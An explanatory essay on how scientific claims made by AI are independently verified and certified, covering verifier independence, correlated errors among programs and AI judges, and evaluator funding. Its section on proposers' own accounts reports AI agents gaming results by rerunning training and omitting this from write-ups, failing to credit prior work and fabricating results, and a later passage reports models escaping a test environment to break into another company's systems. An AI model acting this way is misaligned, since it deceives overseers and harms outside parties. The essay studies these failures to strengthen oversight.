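# Independent verification and auditable certification of scientific claims made by AI

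## Scientific claims made by AI and the ways they are checked

A scientific claim is a statement precise enough that evidence could show it false, such as a theorem, a measured effect or a score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems). AI systems now make such claims in large numbers. An AI agent, which is a language model that runs programs and takes many steps without a person directing each one, can choose a hypothesis, write the code for an experiment, run it, analyse the results and draft a paper. Someone then has to check whether the result holds, and the method depends on the field. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language and let a small program confirm each step. Machine-learning researchers rerun code and retrain models from scratch, chemists make the compound again, and medical researchers run clinical trials. No universal method covers all of these, as Cory-Wright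 notes in *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery*. But the same few roles recur in each field, and an invented example can introduce them.

### One claim from proposal to publication

Suppose an AI agent at a company reports that a new training method lowers error by 5%. The agent is the *proposer*, which means the person, AI system or organisation that puts a claim forward. If the company publishes the result under its own name, it becomes a proposer too.

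The agent's sentence is too vague to check. A 5% reduction could mean that the error rate falls from 20% to 19%, a drop of one twentieth, or from 20% to 15%, a drop of five percentage points. The sentence also omits which test the agent used, which older method it compared against, and how much computing time each method got. The company's researchers therefore specify that, on a named image-recognition test with equal computing time, the new method lowers the average error from 20% to 19%.

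A *verifier* is the program, model, measurement or person that checks a claim. Here the company sends the method to an outside laboratory. Training a model involves random choices, such as the order of the training examples, so the error differs a little from run to run. The laboratory therefore trains ten models with the old method and ten with the new one, and a program scores all twenty on images that nobody used in training.

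Before anyone sees a score, the laboratory writes down a *certification rule*, a procedure that maps specified evidence to a verdict. The rule here is to accept the claim if the new method's average error is at least 0.8 percentage points below the old method's and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero, and to reject it otherwise. The old method's average error is 20.1%, the new method's is 19.2%, and the interval excludes zero, so the verdict is "accept". The laboratory issues a *certificate*, which records that this claim received this verdict under this rule, and the company publishes it with the paper.

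A year later, a rival firm wants to use the method and hires an *auditor*, an outsider who checks whether the laboratory issued the certificate correctly. She recomputes the two averages from the *audit trail*, meaning the stored data, code, logs and decisions, and applies the rule to them, without training any models. This requires a trail to exist, and Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found in *Autonomous Research Agents* that only 38% of 24 research systems released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Unlike the laboratory, the auditor checks only whether the certificate was issued correctly, so if the rule was too lax, the method can still be useless even when the certificate passes her audit.

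### Four meanings of "verified"

The company will probably advertise the method as "verified", a word that can mean at least four things. A check that establishes one of them may not establish the others.

The most modest claim about a result is that it was computed as described. To check this, someone reruns the agent's code on the same data with the same random seeds and sees whether it produces the same result. Researchers call this a reproduction. It catches invented numbers and code that does not do what the paper describes, but not a badly designed experiment, which will produce the same misleading number every time.

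Whether the evidence supports the claim depends on how the experiment was designed. If the agent spent a week tuning the new method's settings but left the old method on its defaults, the 19% can be correctly computed and still be very weak evidence that the new method is better. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, defines *validity* as whether a paper's evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning support its conclusions. Ma argues that validity is often the most laborious thing to check, because authors compress many assumptions and dependencies into prose and every reviewer has to reconstruct them.

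A well-supported claim may still be false, because a fair experiment can give a misleading result by chance, and a true claim may rest on worthless evidence. Outside mathematics, no single check settles whether a claim is true. Researchers can replicate the work by testing the claim again with new data, and trust the claim more each time it passes a test it could have failed.

A claim can also be true but useless. The method may have appeared ten years ago under a different name, or one point of error on that test may make no difference to any application. Ma treats novelty and significance as partly social judgments because they depend on what researchers in a field already know and care about. A reviewer can often form a first opinion of novelty and significance, but rarely of validity, from an abstract and a figure.

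### Why the proposer's own account is not enough

The agent in the example also wrote the report on its own experiment. In 2026, two groups of researchers gave agents real research problems, compared the agents' reports with the work behind them, and found that the reports failed in quite different ways.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that the research group Epoch AI built. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a technique for post-training (the stage that refines a model after its main training) that would beat a strong existing baseline. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method from a human-written paper that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.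 On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training considerably. The figure fell to 15% when the researchers compared scores at similar running times and counted only the part of the method that fell within the task. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

The models' write-ups gave a different impression. When progress stalled, both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look better by chance. In the invented example, suppose the old method's error averages 20% and varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.65 percentage points. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the best of ten runs will on average lie 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, and 20 − 1.54 × 0.65 is almost exactly 19. An agent that runs the old method ten times and reports only the best run can therefore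 say it "lowered error by 5%". Anyone with the code and seeds can reproduce that result, but it isn't evidence that the agent improved the method.

The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", a checkpoint being a saved state of a model during training. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some of the measures, while Sol's omitted them. Both write-ups also described at length mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work the models had drawn on. Owen and Bye do not settle whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence, but they conclude that a person would have to check all of the research carefully, which removes much of the point of delegating it. The pattern continued with the newer GPT-6 Astra, whose training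 data probably included the human paper. It got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, and did not mention it.

The 15% comes from one task with a handful of models, so it is a poor guide to what AI can invent now. The omissions are harder to dismiss because they occurred in several models from two companies. OpenAI has acknowledged worse behavior. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that the system card for GPT-5.6 (the document on a model's tests and risks that accompanies its release) includes instances of the model fabricating research results.

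The other study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), is evidence that even a truthful agent's report needs checking. It used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models take on and how far people can control those personas. The other was how to detect when the data reaching a model for tables have changed in character. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of credit for model use, further credit for graphics processors and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and so knew their own answers, then graded the agents' papers as they would grade a conference submission.

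Both papers failed clearly, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, because the agents showed poor judgment about what their results meant. They rejected promising hypotheses after testing them on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, then presented the failures as findings. In the study of tabular data, the agent tried six statistics of its own design and found that none worked. It concluded that nothing inside the model could provide a useful signal, a step that Viet Nguyen, the original author who graded that paper, called "a huge leap". The agents did manage the engineering: they debugged their machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled finished manuscripts. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and the code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents had dropped their more marketable claims when early tests went badly, and they supplied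 code to reproduce every result.

The agents could also send drafts to a separate copy of the model that was given only the finished paper. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents responded to its criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. One outside reviewing tool did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports.

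The evidence is thin in places, because there were only two papers and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have favoured their own approach to the question. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in different agent software produced nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model or software is a less likely explanation. Kirgis and colleagues released the expert reviews but withheld the detailed logs for the paper that was still unpublished.

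Nguyen and his fellow grader could catch these faults because they had spent months on the same questions. People who oversee AI systems will often lack both the time and the ability to redo the work, so they have to rely on a check that the system does not control, especially if its developers reward it in training for favourable verdicts.

### Cheap claims and expensive checks

Graders like these are scarce. A proper review took days of an expert's time, so Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers. Each agent spent less than half of its $3,000 in model credit to produce its paper, not counting the cost of the processors.

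According to Ma, writing a plausible paper used to take expertise, labour and time, and this kept out much unreliable work before any reviewer saw it. AI has made plausible papers much easier to write without making them comparably easier to check. An author also writes a paper only once, while everyone who wants to verify it has to work through the argument again. If *n* is the number of papers, *c* the effort needed to check one and *K* the total effort that a field can spend on checking, the field can keep up only while *n* × *c* ≤ *K*. A field with 50,000 reviewer-hours a year can give 10,000 papers five hours each. If 100,000 papers arrive, each gets half an hour, or most go unchecked. Some institutions have already begun to ration reviewing effort. In October 2025, Ma reports, the preprint server arXiv started to require that survey articles in computer science pass peer review before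 it would post them, because generative AI had made such articles so quick to write.

AI could also do the checking, but Ma doubts that better models will be enough by themselves. Paper mills and careless authors can keep using unreliable systems even when better ones exist, and in the benchmarks that Ma cites, automatic checkers miss many of the significant errors in manuscripts. Better models could weaken the argument about checkers, but not the one about paper mills and careless authors.

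Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science*. The researchers reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. Nearly half said that their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing, as Gamble (2026) reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, and many wanted help with verifying AI output. These are scientists' own impressions, collected by a team mostly from Google, which sells AI. A backlog can also grow because people have more ideas, so the survey is not evidence that testing has slowed down. Still, the results fit with OpenAI's own survey of 251 scientists. They estimated that ChatGPT let them finish research tasks nearly twice as fast, but about 45% had to spend time checking or correcting its answers, according to UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists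 used ChatGPT to search for ideas*.

Researchers can put off such checking without anything going visibly wrong. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) uses the term *verification debt* for the validation still needed before anyone can rely on an AI contribution. The debt accumulates when a researcher makes a later claim or decision using the contribution without first examining its assumptions and evidence.

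How fast it accumulates depends on the field. In theoretical computer science, AI systems have found improved algorithms, and automatic checking in formal languages such as Lean has made results of this kind much easier to validate, as *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes. Checking has eased less in laboratory science. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall (2026) reports from the same survey of scientists that AI helps them less at the bench. An agent can propose a hundred compounds in an afternoon, but a chemist still has to make and measure each one to find out whether it works.

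## What makes a verifier independent of the proposer

In the invented example, the company sent its training method to an outside laboratory because nobody could rely on the agent's own report. The laboratory's verdict adds something only if the laboratory is independent of the company. *Independence* is the degree to which the verifier's mistakes are unrelated to the proposer's and the proposer cannot influence the verdict. A laboratory that fears losing the company's business may bias its verdict in the company's favor even if its equipment is perfect, and a laboratory under no such pressure will still reproduce the company's error if it runs the company's faulty software.

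NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, cites a definition under which only an independent body can certify a system. But independence comes in degrees, and a second AI reviewer built on the same underlying model as the first may add little. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on AI systems for scientific discovery, recommends that researchers who report a second check state what differed from the first (the data, the family of AI model, the institution, the instrument, the protocol or the analysis) instead of counting evaluators.

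### Five parts that can come apart

The following cases start from a laboratory that has no ties to the company. A public agency pays the laboratory, which designs its own test, has not read the agent's report, and uses its own tools. Each case changes at most one of these conditions.

A verifier's independence depends first on who appoints and pays it. If the company pays the laboratory and can hire a different one next time, the laboratory has a reason to favor the company in borderline decisions. For example, when deciding whether to exclude a training run that crashed halfway, it has a reason to prefer the answer that leads to "accept".

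Suppose instead that the agency pays but the company chooses the question. The company picks the one test, out of ten image-recognition tests, on which the new method does best. The laboratory's figure of 19% is correct, but the certificate misleads anyone who reads it as evidence about image recognition in general.

A laboratory's check is also less independent if its staff have read the agent's report, because they then expect 19%. If their first runs average 19.9%, they look for a bug, but if the runs average 19.1%, they stop looking. Mistakes that favour the claim therefore survive more often than mistakes that count against it, even though nobody was dishonest and the company did not ask for a favourable result.

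Shared methods and data can mislead even staff who have no expectations about the result. The company and the laboratory may both download the same public training images, which include near-copies of some test images. A method may then score better in both the company's and the laboratory's tests only because it memorises more of its training images.

Finally, the two sides can make the same error even when they share nothing in particular. The agent and the laboratory may each leave the old method on its default settings because that is the custom in the field. Their results then agree because both made the same mistake, though neither funding nor communication caused it. An outsider can read a contract to find out who paid, but has to measure whether the errors coincide.

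### Definitions in engineering and standards

Software engineers split independence into three parts. In the 2004 edition of its standard on verification and validation, IEEE (2005), the engineering society, defines them as follows:

- *Technical independence* means that the verifiers took no part in developing the software, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools. If they share a tool with the developers, they first test it for errors that could hide errors in the software, unless it is a standard product with a long history of use.
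- *Managerial independence* means that a separate organisation is responsible for the check. It decides which parts of the software to examine, by what techniques and when, and it can report its findings without the developers' approval.
- *Financial independence* means that an organisation other than the developer controls the verifiers' budget, so that nobody can stop an awkward analysis by moving the money.

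The standard then grades five common arrangements on each part.

| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | An organisation hired by the firm that manages the whole project | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation working side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
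| Internal | Other staff of the developer | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's staff, working alongside the development team | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

The classical form of independence is usually required where a software error could kill people. The current edition of the standard, IEEE (2025), covers hardware and whole systems as well as software.

The grades are open to dispute. *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a US National Research Council committee's study of the Space Shuttle's software, uses the same three parts but is more critical of the modified form. In that form, the verifiers take direction and funding from the organisation that directs and funds the developers. The IEEE treats a separate budget as enough for financial independence, even when one firm manages both the verifiers and the developers.

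Verifiers in the Shuttle programme were independent in some ways but not others. A safety office at the Johnson Space Center had managerial independence because it reported to the centre's director and not to the programme, but the programme partly funded its checks. Intermetrics, an outside contractor, concentrated on the software for ascent and descent. It examined other parts of the software only occasionally, after the programme had identified them as a pressing issue, so the programme partly chose what it checked.

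Distance also has a drawback. The US Air Force told the committee that the farther its verifiers were from the daily work, the longer their findings took to reach the developers. This delay matters less for a finished scientific claim than for software still under construction, because the verifier's job is to reach a verdict, not to help improve the product.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard, classifies a check by who performs it. A *first-party* check is performed by the person or organisation that provides the thing under assessment. A *second-party* check is performed by someone with an interest in using it, such as a buyer. A *third-party* check is performed by a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. In the example, the company's own runs are first-party, a rival's trial before adopting the method would be second-party,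 and the laboratory's test is third-party. If the laboratory acted on the company's behalf and under its control, its test would be first-party, as a consultant's would be under the same conditions, regardless of whose name is on the report.

ISO and IEC also distinguish independence (freedom from another's control or authority) from *impartiality* (objectivity about the outcome). A laboratory that answers to no one can still favor a particular result, perhaps because its director has spent years promoting the method. Neither these definitions nor the IEEE's three parts require checking whether the verifier makes the same errors as the proposer.

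### Who pays and who appoints

The most detailed recent work on who pays and appoints verifiers concerns *independent verification organisations*, licensed expert bodies that would assess whether an AI system meets set criteria for safety and reliability. They would check AI systems rather than scientific results, but a statement that a model meets a requirement is also a claim, and the developer is its proposer.

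*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that AI developers mostly choose and pay their own evaluators. It compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. This selected the most lenient agencies even if none of them lied, and securities backed by risky mortgages carried top ratings until the housing market collapsed.

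Anthropic will directly fund Accenture, the first firm to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that such evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Under the IEEE's definition, a verifier that needs the developer's approval to report lacks managerial independence. Reuters's *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites unnamed sources who said that in early October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what outside evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish. It reserves the right to approve reports by new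 firms. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over the full text.

To stop companies from choosing the verifiers they pay for, Kalkar and colleagues propose a common fund that companies would have to pay into. A separately governed administrator would select and pay the verifiers, who would bid by submitting an evaluation plan before any testing. A company could object to a verifier that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the qualifications. Verifiers would be paid for completing stages of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures, because either bonus would bias them.

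Other industries already use parts of this scheme. US drug companies pay fees that fund the government's review of their own trials. In Britain, a regulated financial firm pays for an outside review even when the regulator, rather than the firm, appoints the reviewer. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the board that hears appeals against its content decisions. The trust separates the board from Meta day to day, but the board still relies on Meta to add money to the trust.

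The history of credit ratings is good evidence of the problem, but nobody has tried the proposed remedy on AI. Most of the bodies it requires do not exist, and all four authors are affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they are writing about the funding of their own field. State laws provide only part of the remedy. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have a yearly audit by someone financially independent of them. California's law of September 2026 lets organisations apply for official status as verifiers, but no developer has to use one. At the federal level, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports.

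Kalkar and colleagues note that evaluators and the staff of AI companies often share professional networks and ideas about which risks matter. A common fund would not solve this problem, because people with the same training may overlook the same things whoever pays them.

### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Suppose two verifiers each accept a share *f* of false claims, and a claim passes only if both accept it. If their errors are independent, a false claim passes with probability *f*². For example, if *f* is 5%, then 0.25% of false claims pass.

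If their errors are correlated, the probability is higher. Let *A* be 1 when the first verifier accepts a false claim and 0 when it rejects one, and define *B* in the same way for the second. Across false claims, each has mean *f* and variance *f*(1 − *f*). The probability that both verifiers accept is the mean of *A* × *B*, which equals the product of the two means plus their covariance. The covariance is the correlation *r* multiplied by the two standard deviations, or *r* · *f*(1 − *f*). Therefore

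P(both accept a false claim) = *f*² + *r* · *f*(1 − *f*)

With *f* = 5%, this gives 0.25% at *r* = 0, about 0.7% at *r* = 0.1, about 2.6% at *r* = 0.5 and 5% at *r* = 1, where the second verifier adds nothing. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the number of false claims that pass.

The correlation in this formula is between the verifiers' errors, not between their verdicts. Suppose half the claims in a pile are true, and two verifiers each accept 95% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones, with independent errors. Each verifier accepts half the pile, so if their verdicts were unrelated, both would accept the same claim 25% of the time. In fact both accept about 45% of the pile, and the correlation between their verdicts is 0.81, because both are usually right. The errors have to be independent *given the truth of the claim*. Among the false claims, one verifier's acceptance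 should not make the other's more likely, and the same should hold for rejections among the true claims.

This condition is hard to meet because some false claims are more convincing than others. Suppose that one false claim in ten contains a subtle error, and that each verifier accepts half of these and none of the rest, so it still accepts 5% of false claims overall. Even if the two verifiers decide independently on any given subtle claim, both accept the same 2.5% of all false claims. This is ten times the 0.25% expected if their errors were independent across all false claims, and *r* is about 0.47. Adding a third verifier of the same kind would reduce the figure only to 1.25%, a hundred times the 0.0125% expected under independence. The errors are correlated because the verifiers find the same claims difficult, even though they share no tools, money or information.

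### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known test of whether people working separately make independent errors comes from software. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. Engineers who calculated the benefit assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

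Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions of a program and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen, all from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared every output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

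Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. From each program's failure rate, the researchers calculated that two or more programs should fail together on about 126 of the million cases if failures were independent. They observed 1,255. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. On two cases, eight programs failed together.

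A shared teacher or campus does not explain the common faults, because all of those in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. The mistakes came from the problem itself. For example, a program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these values. One of their programs failed 231 times as a result, and another failed 37 times, always on cases where the first had also failed.

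Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of any problem are harder and lead different people to make the same mistakes. Their calculation treated every test case as equally likely to make a given program fail, so cases of unequal difficulty would produce more shared failures than it predicted. They also hypothesize that ordinary testing removes each programmer's individual mistakes and leaves the shared ones. If so, in a chain of verifiers, the false claims that get past the first will tend to get past the next as well.

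The experiment used one problem, short programs and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that voting is useless. Supporters of N-version programming still attacked the work. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says that some critics had misstated what the two researchers did.

Later experiments with AI-written programs support both the finding and the caution. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to AI coding agents and obtained 48 programs, in three programming languages, that passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common fault was again geometrical. Many programs calculated the circle through three points instead of the smallest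 circle containing them.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for majority votes among three. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the individual failures, and any two better programs can outvote it. Almost a third of the possible trios still failed on some cases, because at least two members made the same mistake. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) studied 224 smaller programming problems and twelve language models. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have brought, and less than 30% when one model had written all five.

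Measurements like these need many trials. If someone plants 100 false claims to test two verifiers that each accept 5% of them, the expected number that both accept is 0.25 if the errors are independent and 0.7 if *r* is 0.1. In both cases, the most likely number is zero. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence when failures must be as rare as life-critical software requires, and that the informal arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

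### Agreement between methods as evidence

Scientists routinely rely on agreement between methods. Philosophers call a result *robust* if different ways of detecting or deriving it give the same answer. William Wimsatt, who did most to develop the idea, argued in 1981 that scientists use robustness to tell real things from artefacts of one instrument or theory. Each method can go wrong in its own way, so they are unlikely to all arrive at the same wrong answer. Wimsatt also warned that robustness is illusory if the methods share an unnoticed assumption.

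Suppose that one claim in ten is true and that each verifier accepts 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones. One verifier's acceptance raises the probability that a claim is true from 10% to 68%. A second verifier's acceptance raises it to 98% if the two verifiers' errors are independent, but only to 80% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5 among true claims and also among false ones.

Scientists rarely know such correlations, but they can usually show that two methods use different materials, assumptions or theories. Stegenga and Menon, in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, call this *ontic independence*. They object that it does not guarantee the probabilistic independence on which the argument depends, and that agreement between ontically independent methods can even support a hypothesis less than one method alone. For example, suppose the same verifiers always accept the same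 false claims but make independent mistakes about true ones. Both then accept 90.25% of true claims and 5% of false claims, a ratio of about 18 to 1. The ratio for a single verifier is 19 to 1, so the second acceptance slightly weakens the case for the claim.

Schupbach, in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, proposes replacing the requirement of probabilistic independence with the idea that evidence is diverse to the extent that it eliminates rival explanations. If a second laboratory uses a different scoring program but shares the first laboratory's training data, its result helps a lot in ruling out a scoring fault as the explanation for the 19%, but does nothing to rule out near-copies of the test images in the training data. This approach is practical because a verifier can list rival explanations without estimating any correlation. However, it doesn't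 protect against a rival explanation that nobody thought of, which is how Knight and Leveson's programmers went wrong.

Some critics of the idea that varied evidence is better assume that an unreliable source answers at random. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) shows that the idea holds if unreliable sources are systematically biased instead. Two tests with the same bias will keep agreeing however often someone repeats them, so a different kind of test is more informative. Systematic bias seems the better model for a faulty scoring program, which gives the same wrong answer every time.

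*Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims* defends the value of agreement between tests on more modest grounds by distinguishing the strength of evidence from its security. A second test may add little strength but still be valuable because it can support the assumption that the first test worked, or serve as a backup if that assumption is false.

The argument is weakest for theoretical models and simulations. Every model contains simplifications that its makers know to be false. If a result stays the same when they replace one simplification with another, the first probably did not produce it. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* sets out this defence, due to Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, and notes that it works only if the simplifications are independent of one another. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that models cannot meet this condition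 in the probabilistic form the defence requires. An AI agent that reports the same result from fifty variants of one simulation has shown that the result does not depend on what it varied, but it has not tested the assumptions that all fifty share.

### When the proposer supplies all the evidence

A verifier with its own budget, staff and methods may still see only what the proposer hands over. Michigan's auditor general, a state official not appointed by any software company, examined an algorithm used by the state's unemployment agency. Kalkar and colleagues report that the agency depended on an outside developer for its data and failed to supply credible, complete and timely records, which impeded later audits. They also quote a description of evaluators as "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them" when they see only what a developer chooses to show.

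Whether a verifier that relies on the proposer's evidence counts as independent depends on the kind of evidence. The proposer can write every line of a formal proof, and a proof checker will still reject an invalid step, because the proof contains everything the checker needs to test it. Code and data are less reliable evidence because a laboratory can rerun the code on the data but cannot see runs that the proposer left out, such as the other nine when the proposer reports only a lucky best of ten.

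Records of past events are the worst case, because the verifier can only read them. Suppose that 3% of false claims come with records that look exactly as they would if the claims were true. Every verifier that works from those records alone will accept that 3%. Ten verifiers with different employers may all be independent of the proposer by the definition ISO and IEC use and still accept the same false claims, because they rely on the same evidence.

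Outside evaluators with more access could look for evidence that nobody had selected for them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the two groups could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work.

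That remedy weakens another part of independence. Kalkar and colleagues object that evaluators who work inside a company do so on the company's terms, and the IEEE warns that working side by side with developers can compromise technical independence. Both worries are reasonable, but lack of access seems worse for claims that rest on private records. A verifier with friends in the company might still report a damaging file, but no verifier can report a file it never sees. If the company refuses access, Kalkar and colleagues would let the verifier return a verdict of "insufficient evidence". Without that option, a proposer could improve its chances of an "accept" by withholding evidence that might lead to a "reject".

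## AI models checking the work of other AI models

Human reviewers are scarce, so the easiest verifier for a laboratory to add is another AI model. It costs little, works in minutes, and can read every line of a long log. But *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) notes that systems of several AI agents typically run one underlying model in different roles, so the checker is often the same model that did the work. The agents in the six-day research experiment, for example, sent drafts to a separate copy of the model that had written them.

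A model that checks a claim may make the same mistakes as the model that proposed it, even if the two come from different companies. Companies train their models on much of the same text, so two models may have learned the same false fact. They also use similar training methods, which could leave the same gaps in reasoning. A model may also give higher marks to answers that resemble what it would have written. Researchers have measured how often models err together and how much they favour their own answers, but nobody has cleanly separated the effects of shared data and shared methods.

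### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, such pairs agreed 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random picks among them would agree a third of the time. In a second collection, of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

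A tempting wrong option can mislead unrelated models, much as hard cases misled Knight and Leveson's programmers, so high agreement alone does not show that shared training is the cause. Kim and colleagues therefore looked at which pairs of models agreed most. In the larger collection, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and about 8 points higher for two with the same architecture (the design of the network). In the smaller collection, an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy was associated with 5 or 6 more points of agreement, compared with only 2 for a shared company. The best models of two rival companies can therefore have more mistakes in common than two weak models from one company.

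Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that allows for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their answers were otherwise unrelated. Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of five-option questions right. By chance, both are right on 64% of the questions and both pick the same one of the four wrong options on another 1%, so chance agreement is 65%. If they actually agree on 79%, κ is (0.79 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.4. The full version of κ also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models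 in its group that came from other developers. κ rose with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the rise.

A model grading without an answer key will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrate weaker models for this reason, especially those from the same company, and underrate stronger ones. When Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the free-text answers of 39 models, all nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, where the answers are known, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

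Both studies rely heavily on multiple-choice questions and use models that are now old, but newer work has found similar results. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. The correlations were stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

### What a panel of models is worth

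If one extra model adds little, a laboratory might ask twenty. When *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r*, their combined vote carries about as much information as a smaller number of independent votes:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

*SynthAVE* (2026) applies this formula to a panel of 21 AI judges that checked product labels for online shops. The average correlation was 0.36, so the panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same sort could not raise its worth above 1 / 0.36, or about 2.8. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine was worth 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on the same 5% or so of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

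Asking the same model repeatedly helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that repeated votes from small Qwen3 models had a correlation of at least 0.94 on one benchmark. Using five votes instead of one raised the smallest model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Using models from different families (series from the same developer) helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. *Hidden Clones* (2026) gives 0.67 and 0.53 for models that answer questions about images. If the *SynthAVE* figures also held among false claims, and two judges each accepted 5% of those claims, the correlation formula for two verifiers implies that both would accept 2.8% of them if the judges came from one family and 1.9% if they came from two, compared with 0.25% for independent judges.

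Some of this correlation may come from the answer keys. If the human label on an item is wrong or arguable, competent judges are all marked wrong on it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) lists disagreement among human raters and shared training as possible causes of shared errors, but could not tell them apart. The true correlations may therefore be lower than the measured ones.

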